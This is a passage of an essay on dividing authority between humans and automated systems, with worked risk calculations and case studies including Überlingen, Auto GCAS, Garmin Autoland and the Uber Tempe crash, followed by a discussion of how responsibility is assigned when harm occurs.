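| 800 clear scans, 40 with the disease | 8 misses, 40 false alarms; loss 200, or 0.25 per scan | 2 misses, 20 false alarms; loss 60, or 0.075 per scan |
| 200 unclear scans, 20 with the disease | 4 misses, 20 false alarms; loss 100, or 0.5 per scan | 10 misses, 40 false alarms; loss 240, or 1.2 per scan |

The human and the machine each make 12 misses and 60 false alarms over all 1,000 scans, so a hospital that compared only the totals would conclude they were interchangeable. It should instead send clear scans to the machine and unclear ones to the human.

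To compare this with a human reviewing every scan, we have to assume how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose the reviewer sees the machine's answer each time and corrects a third of its errors, but wrongly overrules it on 2 scans with the disease and 15 without it.

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Total loss | Scans the human reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 12 | 60 | 300 | 1,000 |
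| Machine alone | 12 | 60 | 300 | 0 |
| Human reviews every machine answer | 10 | 55 | 255 | 1,000 |
| Each scan goes to the better reader | 6 | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Dividing the scans halves the number of misses and leaves the human with a fifth of the reading. To match this, a reviewer would have to correct nearly half of the machine's errors without overruling any correct answers. In this example, the weights given to misses and false alarms don't affect who gets which scans, because the better reader makes fewer errors of both kinds. If the machine missed fewer cases than the human but raised more false alarms, the allocation would depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is a judgment about patients' interests that accuracy tests can't settle.

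The gain comes entirely from the two readers having different weaknesses. If human and machine err on exactly the same scans, the loss is 300 however the hospital divides the work. Review also fails in that case, because a reviewer misled by the same scans will agree with the machine's mistakes. Before dividing a task, designers should therefore count how often both are wrong on the same case, which their separate error rates don't show.

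Dividing the task can increase the loss if the hospital misjudges the readers' strengths. Suppose the machine's accuracy figures come from another hospital, and with this hospital's scanners it misses 10 of the 40 diseased clear scans instead of 2. If the hospital still sends it the clear scans, the total is 14 misses and 40 false alarms, a loss of 320, which is more than with the human alone. If the hospital had each reader's strengths backwards, the loss would be 440.

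Someone also has to sort the scans. If a random tenth of each kind goes to the wrong reader, the loss rises only from 160 to 188, and if half do, the gain disappears. But sorting errors may not be random, because when the machine does the sorting, as in MASAI, it is also likely to give a cancer it fails to recognise a low score and so less human attention. Nobody would look at such a scan in the imagined hospital, whereas one radiologist still did in MASAI.

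The example also lets us quantify Dekker and Woods's objection. The human's results on unclear scans were measured when most scans were easy. Someone who sees only difficult scans may tire sooner or become more alert. For extra misses alone to cancel the gain, the human would have to miss 11 of the 20 diseased unclear scans instead of 4. That seems unlikely here, but where the expected gain is small, a modest decline in human performance could cancel it.

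The same reasoning works when control moves back and forth during a task. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) describes a software "manager" trained to choose between a human and an automated driver in a driving simulation. The manager made a new choice only when the car broke a safety limit, such as getting too close to another vehicle. When one driver was much better, the manager learned to prefer that driver. When the two were more evenly matched and conditions varied, the pair in some cases scored about 187 per cent of what the better driver scored alone. The simulation leaves out most of what makes real handovers difficult, including the time a person needs to regain control.

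In the imagined hospital, having a human review every scan costs 95 units more than dividing the scans between human and machine, and requires five times as much human reading. A defender of human command might accept both because a person who sees every scan may notice that the machine has started to miss things. When the machine reads 800 scans alone, the hospital needs another way to detect those misses.

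## Deciding who prevails when human and machine disagree or time runs out

A hospital that has a radiologist and an AI system read the same scan can compare their answers before anyone treats the patient. In a car or an aircraft, the human and the machine may try to move the same controls in the same second, so the designer has to decide beforehand whose action takes effect and what happens if the human does nothing.

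### Four degrees of machine authority

Designers can choose among four arrangements, which the table lists in order of how much authority the machine has.

| The machine may | Example in a car | Example in an aircraft | Who prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | An alarm tells the driver to brake | A display tells the pilot to climb | The human |
| Resist, but yield to force | The steering wheel stiffens against a lane change | The controls push back as the aircraft nears a safety limit | The human, by pushing harder |
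| Act if the human does not | The car brakes for a distracted driver | A fighter jet pulls up before it hits the ground | The machine, unless the human has an override and time to use it |
| Block the human's action | The car ignores the steering wheel for a moment | The computers refuse to bank the aircraft any further | The machine |

The order does not show whether the machine is opposing a human decision, which matters to the people involved. An emergency brake acts when the driver is doing nothing, so it usually doesn't overrule a decision. A stiffened steering wheel resists something the driver has decided to do, even though the driver can overpower it.

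### Inagaki and Sheridan's two cases

If computers never made mistakes, blocking and automatic action would always be the safest choices. Inagaki and Sheridan examine how much of that advantage remains when the computer can misjudge both the traffic and the driver. In the first case they analyse, the driver has not taken an action the situation calls for, such as braking for the car ahead. In the second, the driver has begun an action that does not fit the situation, such as moving into the next lane while a faster car approaches from behind.

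In the braking case the computer checks the traffic first. If it judges the traffic unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it steps in only if it concludes that the driver is not. As before, U and S stand for unsafe and safe traffic, A and NA for a driver who is or is not acting, and quotation marks for the computer's judgment. IA means that the driver initiates the action after a warning. When the traffic is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the chances of preventing an accident are:

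Warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Automatic braking is therefore at least as good as a warning at preventing this accident, and better whenever some drivers fail to respond to the warning. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the warning or the brakes work whenever the computer triggers them, and that braking then prevents the collision.

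The computer can also step in when it should not. If the traffic is unsafe but the driver is already braking, it does so with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). A superfluous warning may confuse or annoy the driver, while superfluous braking only feels a little stronger than the driver expected. This should be rare, because a car can easily detect whether someone is pressing the pedal. The more serious error occurs when the traffic is safe and the driver rightly does nothing:

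False intervention: P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

This probability is the same for a warning and for automatic braking, but a false warning makes drivers trust the system less, while false braking risks a rear-end collision.

Inagaki and Sheridan give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the computer detects 98 per cent of unsafe situations and 99 per cent of cases in which the driver is not braking, and that drivers heed 70 per cent of warnings. Warnings would then prevent about 68 per cent of the accidents (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.7), and automatic braking would prevent about 97 per cent (0.98 × 0.99).

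### Stopping a lane change

In the lane-change case the computer makes its checks in the opposite order. It monitors the driver for signs of an intended lane change, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and checks the next lane only if it finds them. It can then warn the driver or intervene in the steering. With soft protection the wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it. With hard protection the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. BO means that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre.

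Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

An intention to change lanes is harder to detect than a foot on the pedal, so suppose the computer recognises only 90 per cent of intended lane changes and, as before, 98 per cent of unsafe situations. If 70 per cent of drivers abandon the lane change after a warning and 85 per cent do so when the wheel stiffens (soft protection), a warning prevents 62 per cent of these accidents, soft protection 75 per cent and hard protection 88 per cent.

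Warnings, soft protection and hard protection all interfere with a safe lane change equally often, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). The driver can carry on after a false warning and can override soft protection, but loses the chance to change lanes under hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan treat this mainly as an inconvenience, but it could be much worse if the driver was swerving around something the computer had not detected. They also doubt that engineers can make P("U"|S) very small. Engineers tend to accept extra false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and no single threshold suits both a cautious driver and a confident one.

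The computer may also wrongly infer that the driver intends to change lanes. A warning is then a nuisance, but a driver who isn't turning the wheel may never notice that the car has stiffened or disabled it. In this case, the more intrusive measures bother drivers less than a warning does, as long as no alarm accompanies them.

### Adding base rates and costs

These formulas give the chance of a good or bad outcome once a situation has arisen. They leave out how often each situation arises and how much harm each outcome does. The next example adds both to the braking case, again with invented numbers.

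Suppose a car meets a million traffic situations. In ten of them, the traffic is unsafe and the driver is not braking. The rest are safe, but the computer misreads 1 in 10,000 of them as unsafe.

| In a million situations | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 10 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| False interventions | 99 false warnings | 99 false brakings |

Automatic braking prevents about 2.9 more accidents than warnings do, but it also turns 99 false warnings into false brakings. It is worthwhile if an accident does more than about 34 (99 ÷ 2.9) times as much harm as the extra harm from a false braking over a false warning. The gain disappears if one false braking in 34 causes a collision as serious as those the system prevents.

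The figure of 34 depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about 100 if drivers act on 90 per cent of warnings, because the brake then has less to add. It rises to about 340 if the computer misreads 1 safe situation in 1,000. Nearly all traffic is safe, so even if the computer is right about 99.9 per cent of safe situations, its errors there can easily outnumber the dangers it detects. Even with the original assumptions, about ten of every eleven interventions are false.

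That proportion also casts doubt on the assumption that drivers heed 70 per cent of warnings. Drivers who find that ten alarms in eleven are false will probably respond less often. If they heed only half, the threshold falls to about 20 and the argument for automatic braking becomes stronger. Designers should therefore measure how drivers respond after months of living with the system and its false alarms.

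### When the computer's checks fail together

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the probabilities because they assume that the computer's two checks fail independently. This assumption would be wrong if a single cause could make both checks fail, such as a fault in a shared processor or low sun that dazzles both the road-facing and driver-facing cameras.

Whether the failures are independent matters very little for braking. With success rates of 98 and 99 per cent, the chance that both checks succeed must lie between 97 and 98 per cent, however the failures coincide. Independence matters much more for errors that require two mistakes at once, as in the lane-change case, where the computer might infer a manoeuvre that the driver does not intend and also detect a car that is not there. If each mistake has a chance of 1 in 100 and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, and Inagaki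 and Sheridan reasonably call such combinations negligible. But if one fault causes both mistakes, the combination could be as common as 1 in 100. A reviewer should therefore ask for the measured rate of joint failures wherever a safety case multiplies two small probabilities.

### What drivers accept

In driving-simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic intervention. Inagaki and Sheridan report that when drivers disregarded warnings, the warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic braking or hard protection, in which the system blocks an unsafe lane change. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did.

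These drivers were reluctant to let the simulated computer block them even though it never made an error. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but not one that stops them from doing what they want. The results fit this conjecture, but other differences between braking and steering might also explain them. The experiments also do not show whether drivers would still welcome the automatic brake after it had stopped them several times unnecessarily.

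Inagaki and Sheridan's remedy is to let the machine take authority without the human's approval and let the human take it back. Soft protection already works this way, and they suggest an override might also solve the problem of false braking.

### The cost of changing hands

Taking back control requires attention and effort, and people don't always do it when they should. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models both facts mathematically. A human and a machine share one goal, and only one of them has control at a time. When the human has control, it passes to the machine only if both agree. When the machine has control, the human can override it without the machine's agreement, but does so only with probability p. This probability is high for an alert operator and low for one who is tired or trusts the machine.

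In a simplified version, each cost is a single number. Let D be the future cost the team saves if the human takes control now. Let h be the cost of the human's part in a change of control, which is the effort of shifting attention, and let a be the cost of the machine's part.

- If the human tries to override alone, the team gains pD − h on average, so trying is worthwhile when D is greater than h/p.
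- If both agree to a handover, the change is certain and the team gains D − h − a.

The agreed handover is better than the override when D is greater than a/(1 − p). Overriding alone is therefore the best choice for some values of D only if h/p is less than a/(1 − p), that is, if p is greater than h/(h + a).

Banik and Hovakimyan use h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.6. For an alert operator (p = 0.7), a lone override is best when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is best above that. For an inattentive operator (p = 0.3), a lone override is never best, so the machine has to offer the handover itself, which is worthwhile once D exceeds 0.5. An override button is therefore a weak safeguard when the person is unlikely to press it, and the machine should alert the person or ask them to take over.

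The model requires an estimate of p, and Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the operator overrides the machine when it has control and has not asked for help. This count could mislead, because an operator who seldom intervenes may be inattentive or may be working with a machine that seldom needs correcting. To tell which, someone would have to look only at the occasions when an override was needed.

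The test used a simulated drone descending to a target altitude, with a simulated human. Across 1,000 runs, the model's switching policy had an average cost of 40.5, which was 6 per cent lower than with the human always in control (43.2) and 11 per cent lower than with the machine always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35 and 47 per cent, which contradicts its own results. A simple rule that gave the human control whenever the drone was far from its target had an average cost of 55.3, worse than never switching.

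Banik and Hovakimyan set the human's values of p by hand. Their whole simulated descent lasted three seconds, while Eriksson and Stanton's drivers typically needed more than four just to take the wheel. Banik and Hovakimyan's result is a warning about careless switching rules, but it does not yet show that the model would improve a real handover.

### Limits on what a pilot can do

Aircraft makers have had to choose between hard and soft limits for decades. Airbus introduced hard limits on the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces of that aircraft and its successors prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, stalling the wing by raising the nose too far, or manoeuvring hard enough to overload the structure. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777 and later the 787. The controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches a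 limit, but the pilot can exceed it by applying more force.

Supporters of hard limits argue that they let a pilot react without hesitation. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick fully back and get the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make, without judging how close it is to stalling. Supporters of soft limits argue that a pilot may one day need to exceed a limit for a reason no designer foresaw, and that overstressing the aircraft is better than crashing it. Comparing the two makers' accident rates would not show which approach is safer, because their aircraft differ in many other ways.

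Hard limits need reliable data. When Airbus's computers detect that their data are bad, they withdraw some of the protections and leave more to the pilot. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers failed to detect false data, which set off a protection that pushed the nose down.

An aircraft can also combine a warning with active correction. The University of Illinois paper *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype that reverses the usual roles, with the automation monitoring the pilot and intervening when necessary. In its passive mode, a display shows how close the aircraft is to several safety limits. In its active mode, the system also corrects control inputs that would make the aircraft uncontrollable. The designers call this human-centred, although the active mode overrules the human. They planned to test the prototype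 with pilots next.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system (regulators call such systems ACAS). TCAS units on nearby aircraft exchange signals and calculate how soon the aircraft will be closest to each other. At high altitude they alert the crews about 48 seconds before that point, and at about 35 seconds they issue a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

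TCAS only warns, so by design the human had the final say. But the Tupolev's crew received contradictory instructions from TCAS and a human controller in Zurich. The US aviation regulator's case study, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew obeys |
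| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is ahead to their right; it is to their left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a command to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was poorly placed to guide them because he was working alone at two screens ten feet apart, and maintenance had disabled both the visual alert for converging aircraft and the telephones. A German controller who could see the danger tried three times to call him.

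TCAS had the better information, but the commander had little reason to know that. The Tupolev's operations manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing operator's manual, however, clearly instructed crews to follow TCAS. Investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own procedures.

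The two aircraft collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the German investigators' finding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other if both crews had ignored it, since the collision happened more than 1,000 feet below the altitude the Boeing would then have kept. When several people and machines have to act together, everyone must know who prevails, and this may matter as much as choosing the better party.

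### The rule after Überlingen

In 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, had circulated training objectives under which pilots "should" follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. FlightGlobal reported that after the collision, the German investigators asked ICAO to make this mandatory. Japan made the same request after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001. According to MiGFlug, ICAO changed its rules in November 2003.

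The current British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's wording forbids manoeuvring in the direction opposite to the advisory, and says that stall, windshear (a sudden change of wind) and ground proximity warnings take priority over TCAS. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the manoeuvre is over.

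Pilots are also not allowed to rely on their own eyes instead of the advisory. ICAO notes that the aircraft they can see may not be the one that set off the advisory, particularly at night. In 2013 the European regulator, EASA, asked manufacturers to remove from flight manuals anything that let crews disregard an advisory because they could see the other aircraft (EASA, 2013).

Regulators thus gave a machine priority over a human controller, but the pilot still moves the aircraft's controls and may refuse to obey the machine if obeying would be dangerous. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command also remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. The pilot's right to refuse keeps this consistent with the principle that responsibility should not exceed authority, but the right is narrow, and a pilot has only seconds to decide whether it applies.

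### Pulling up before the ground

Fighter pilots can faint in hard turns, and an unconscious pilot cannot follow a resolution advisory. Pilots can also lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

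The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts without waiting for the pilot, who can override it. It compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre and regained it as the aircraft was recovering.

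The system deliberately waits until the last instant because fighter pilots' missions often require them to fly low and steeply, and a computer that pulled up at every approach to the ground would be intolerable. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, says the system is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Waiting also reduces false activations, as it does for an emergency brake.

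Tucker Hamilton, who directed testing of the F-35 fighter, told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the first objective was to do no harm. He wanted to be sure the system never caused a crash or became a nuisance, and he warned pilots not to use it as a crutch.

To apply the calculation to Auto GCAS, we would also need to know how often it has pulled up needlessly and how often it has failed to act, and a count of saves includes neither. Still, the laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, and the military has been extending it to more aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019. In November 2025 the US Navy began seeking the software changes needed to use it on the F/A-18E/F and EA-18G, according to AIAA (2025), the US professional body for aerospace engineers.

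Auto GCAS is easier to justify than most machine takeovers. The terrain does not move, almost no pilot intends to hit it, and the system returns control within seconds. A car's automatic emergency braking has to estimate what other drivers are doing, so its error rate will be higher.

### The first emergency use of Autoland

Garmin's Autoland takes over for much longer. It can choose an airport, fly there, talk to air traffic control and land a small aircraft without human help. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself. Garmin designed it for when the pilot can no longer fly the aircraft.

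Autoland's first complete use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically because of the low cabin pressure and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Early news reports said the pilot had been incapacitated, but FlightGlobal reports that the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

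The mistaken reports came from the machine. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) describes a recording in which the machine's automated voice reports "pilot incapacitation" to the controller. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, the computer judged the situation correctly and the humans wrongly. The error did no harm that day. But a controller who believes nobody on board can fly will not ask the crew what they intend to do, so an automated message should report only what the machine has detected.

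The case also does not fit the usual picture of a conflict, because the pilots could have taken authority back from the machine but judged that it should keep it. The machine had taken that authority without the pilots' consent, which Billings's principles do not permit. A defender of human command can say that the crew remained in command throughout, while a supporter of shared responsibility can argue that they were safer because the machine acted without their consent.

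One landing is weak evidence of reliability. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this was still its only recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). A system that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing a single trial, so confidence in Autoland has to come mostly from the testing behind its certification.

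### Whether to keep a human override

The main reason for keeping an override is that a machine can be wrong without detecting it, and a person may have evidence that the machine lacks. Auto GCAS and Autoland both have an override, even though they exist for pilots who may be unable to use it. An override also gives pilots authority that matches their legal responsibility. The simulator experiments suggest that people will accept a powerful machine more readily if they can overrule it.

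The argument for removing the override is that people may use it at the wrong moment. A driver who changes lanes without seeing the car alongside will push through a stiff steering wheel because they still think the lane is clear. The Tupolev's commander, too, was confident when he disregarded the TCAS instruction. An override can also harm people who had no part in the decision. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* warns that a crew that ignores an advisory restricts the choices open to the other aircraft's system. That system then protects the other aircraft less well than if the first aircraft had carried no such system.

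We can estimate which consideration is stronger by extending the braking illustration. In a million situations, the car brakes correctly 9.7 times and falsely 99 times. Suppose the driver can cancel the braking, which helps when the braking is false but causes an accident when it is necessary. If an accident is 34 times as harmful as a false braking, the override reduces total harm as long as the driver is at least 3.3 times as likely to cancel a false braking as a necessary one. Most drivers who are looking at the road could probably manage that. But if an accident is 1,000 times as harmful, the driver must be about 98 times as likely to cancel a false braking. A driver who cancels nine in ten false brakings must then cancel fewer than one in a hundred necessary ones, and a startled person who has just looked up from a phone may well do worse.

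The calculation assumes that the driver has time to cancel. If the braking ends within a second, the override has almost no effect, and the designer should work on reducing false brakings instead.

Whether a person should be able to override the machine depends on the task. An override is most valuable when the person is alert, has independent evidence and has a few seconds to act. It is least valuable when the machine intervenes because the person has missed something, or when others depend on a coordinated response. Where the designer is unsure, soft protection, which a person can overcome with deliberate effort, is a reasonable compromise. It prevents some careless overrides but does not stop a person who is confident and wrong.

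Designers also have to decide what happens after an override. Pilots of the 737 MAX could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again soon after they released the switch, and they lost control of the aircraft even though each override had worked. An override should therefore keep the machine from acting again until the human allows it, or until it has new evidence from a source other than the sensor it acted on before.

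How much the human has to take back also matters. Buffalo River Aviation listed the all-or-nothing design of Garmin's emergency systems among the crew's reasons for leaving Autoland engaged. The pilots could not let it fly the aircraft while they chose the airport and spoke to the controller. If they had disagreed with it about any one of these things, they would have had to take over all of them, in cloud and ice, just after the cabin had lost pressure.

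## Settling who answers for harm

Even when designers carefully divide authority between a person and a machine, someone will occasionally be hurt. People trying to decide who is responsible can then go wrong by finding nobody they can fairly blame, or by blaming the person closest to the harm for a failure that others largely shaped.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the lack of anyone to blame when a machine causes harm. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either responsible for that behaviour, and that society must either do without such machines or accept a gap that traditional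 ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The gap is narrower than this suggests, because a manufacturer that cannot predict a particular mistake can usually foresee that its machine will make some mistakes. It can test the machine, restrict where people use it and monitor how it performs, and if it does none of these it is at fault in the ordinary way. A gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still caused harm. Ryan and colleagues explain that this is a particular risk with machine learning because engineers cannot test such systems completely and have not yet agreed on what good practice requires. Some philosophers welcome the gap because it spares individuals from undeserved blame. Ryan and colleagues reply that unclear duties expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from accidents.

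The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the opposite problem the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term "liability sink" means much the same, describing an operator who has to answer for a machine's output without having created it, and perhaps without being able to understand it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy results, but also for enforcing the software's bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

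A responsibility gap can also produce a moral crumple zone. When an organisation has not settled beforehand who must do what, everyone involved can plausibly say someone else was responsible, and blame may fall on the person who last touched the controls because they are the easiest to identify.

### The York method

Ryan and colleagues propose a way to settle duties before a machine goes into use. It rests on one form of sentence, "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission. In outline, a team of engineers, lawyers and users would proceed as follows:

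1. List the actors, including those who develop, supply and regulate the machine.
2. Write the sentence for each duty, and state whether it is a task, a moral duty or a legal duty. Mark what an AI system does with an asterisk, because it can have only tasks.
3. List the resources that each duty produces or needs, such as a warning or a set of training data, and note who uses them.
4. Examine each duty and resource for faults. It may be missing, insufficient, late or incorrect. Two actors may have the same duty, or duties that conflict. The duty may also belong to an unsuitable actor, or to one who already has too much to do.
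5. Work out what harm each fault could cause, and give someone the task of preventing it.

The analysis should include the resources that one actor produces and another uses, because a list of duties alone would not show how one actor's failure can lead to another's. For example, an AI system watches for pedestrians and produces a collision warning, which a safety driver uses to decide when to intervene. If the warning is late, the driver will probably intervene late too, and may have to answer for a delay that began with the system.

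### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 shows how the method works after an accident. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The car approached at 45 mph and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake in time to avoid it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, so any emergency response was left to the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

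The table applies the method to the investigators' findings.

| Actor | Responsible for | Resource | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system* | Predicting the paths of people near the car | Collision warning | Late: it recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Safety driver | Watching the road and taking over | View of the road, and any warning | Late: she was looking at a phone |
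| Uber | Providing emergency braking | Volvo's own warning and braking systems | Missing: Uber had deactivated them without fully replacing them |
| Uber | Checking that safety drivers paid attention | Video from a camera facing the driver | Insufficient: Uber rarely reviewed the recordings |
| Uber | Providing enough people to supervise the car | A second operator | Missing: Uber had cut the crew from two to one |
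| Uber | Managing the risks of its tests | Risk assessments | Insufficient |
| State of Arizona | Vetting companies' test plans | An application to review | Missing: the state had no approval process focused on safety |

The safety driver's row combines two duties of very different difficulty. One was to respond when the system ran out of options, 1.2 seconds before impact. Even the fastest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took about two seconds to resume control, though none of them faced an emergency. The other was to watch the road throughout. NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force, so Vasquez failed to do something possible in those few seconds. It is much more doubtful that one person could have watched reliably for whole shifts, alone, in a car that nearly always drove itself. The investigators called her distraction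 a typical effect of automation complacency, the habit of paying less attention to trusted automation, and found that Uber had no effective measures against it.

Htin treats her behaviour as the brain's natural response to passive monitoring. That explains why some safety driver was likely to stop watching sooner or later, but her phone records indicated that she was streaming a television programme, which is more than a lapse of attention. According to Newsday (2023), however, her lawyers said the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If they were right, the table needs another entry, because her employer's messages were distracting her from her duty to watch the road.

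Prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that a crash would eventually happen with only one employee in the car. Ryan and colleagues regard Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family as a missed opportunity, because it meant no court examined the company's civil liability.

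The NTSB's investigators gave the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as contributing factors. These conclusions are not a verdict, because the NTSB does not assign blame. US law also bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Vasquez was partly a moral crumple zone. She deserved some blame, because she could have watched the road. But all seven duties in the table were performed badly or not at all, and she held only one of them. She was the only party to face a criminal court.

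The method is better for identifying failed duties than for measuring blame. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its weak risk analysis, because its staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising concerns. That pressure may excuse an employee, but it is a poor excuse for the company, whose managers could have relieved it. Ryan and colleagues accept that these judgments may be highly subjective, and leave the criteria for making them to later work.

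They also applied the method before any accident, to a system they were developing. It predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months, and the doctor is free to disregard it. They found that nobody had the task of checking the software tools used to build the system. In an extract listing seven possible problems, the developer could deal with two. The remedies for the other five relied largely on the doctor, who would consult the system's explanations, talk to the patient or trust professional judgment. Each remedy is reasonable on its own, but together they lengthen the consultation and leave the doctor answering for flaws that other people introduced. A reviewer should therefore add up the remedies that fall to each person. Nobody has yet compared such an analysis with what later went wrong, so it is unknown whether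 the method prevents accidents.

### Whether a machine can be answerable

An automated system can fail at a task even when everyone involved did their own part reasonably well. One response is to hold the machine itself accountable.

Most philosophers deny that a machine can itself be responsible for harm. Porter and colleagues list the reasons these philosophers give: machines cannot feel, are not conscious, do not understand, or do not act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues themselves argue that machines lack choice, but they have to explain what human choice adds, because an AI agent can also decline a request, and philosophers have long disputed whether people could ever have acted otherwise. The argument that machines cannot feel is more persuasive for punishment, because switching off a machine that cannot suffer and has nothing to lose punishes nobody. It does not apply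 to compensation, which a machine could pay if it had money or insurance.

If only people and institutions can be answerable, designers must pair each of the machine's tasks with a human or corporate duty to specify it, check it and correct it. The machine must also keep records that are good enough for people to tell afterwards whether the specifying, checking or correcting failed. The first row of the Tempe table would need to be paired with Uber's responsibility for establishing how well its system predicted people's paths.

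People who think machines could be morally responsible usually argue from function. A machine that recognised moral reasons, acted on them and changed its conduct in response to criticism would have what we look for when we hold one another responsible. We already hold other people responsible without being able to inspect their consciousness, and List's comparison with companies suggests that a responsible agent need not be human. In practice, however, nobody knows how to build such a machine or confirm that someone has built one. Ryan and colleagues mention a proposal to program AI systems to be responsible, but note that practical methods for doing so are unknown.

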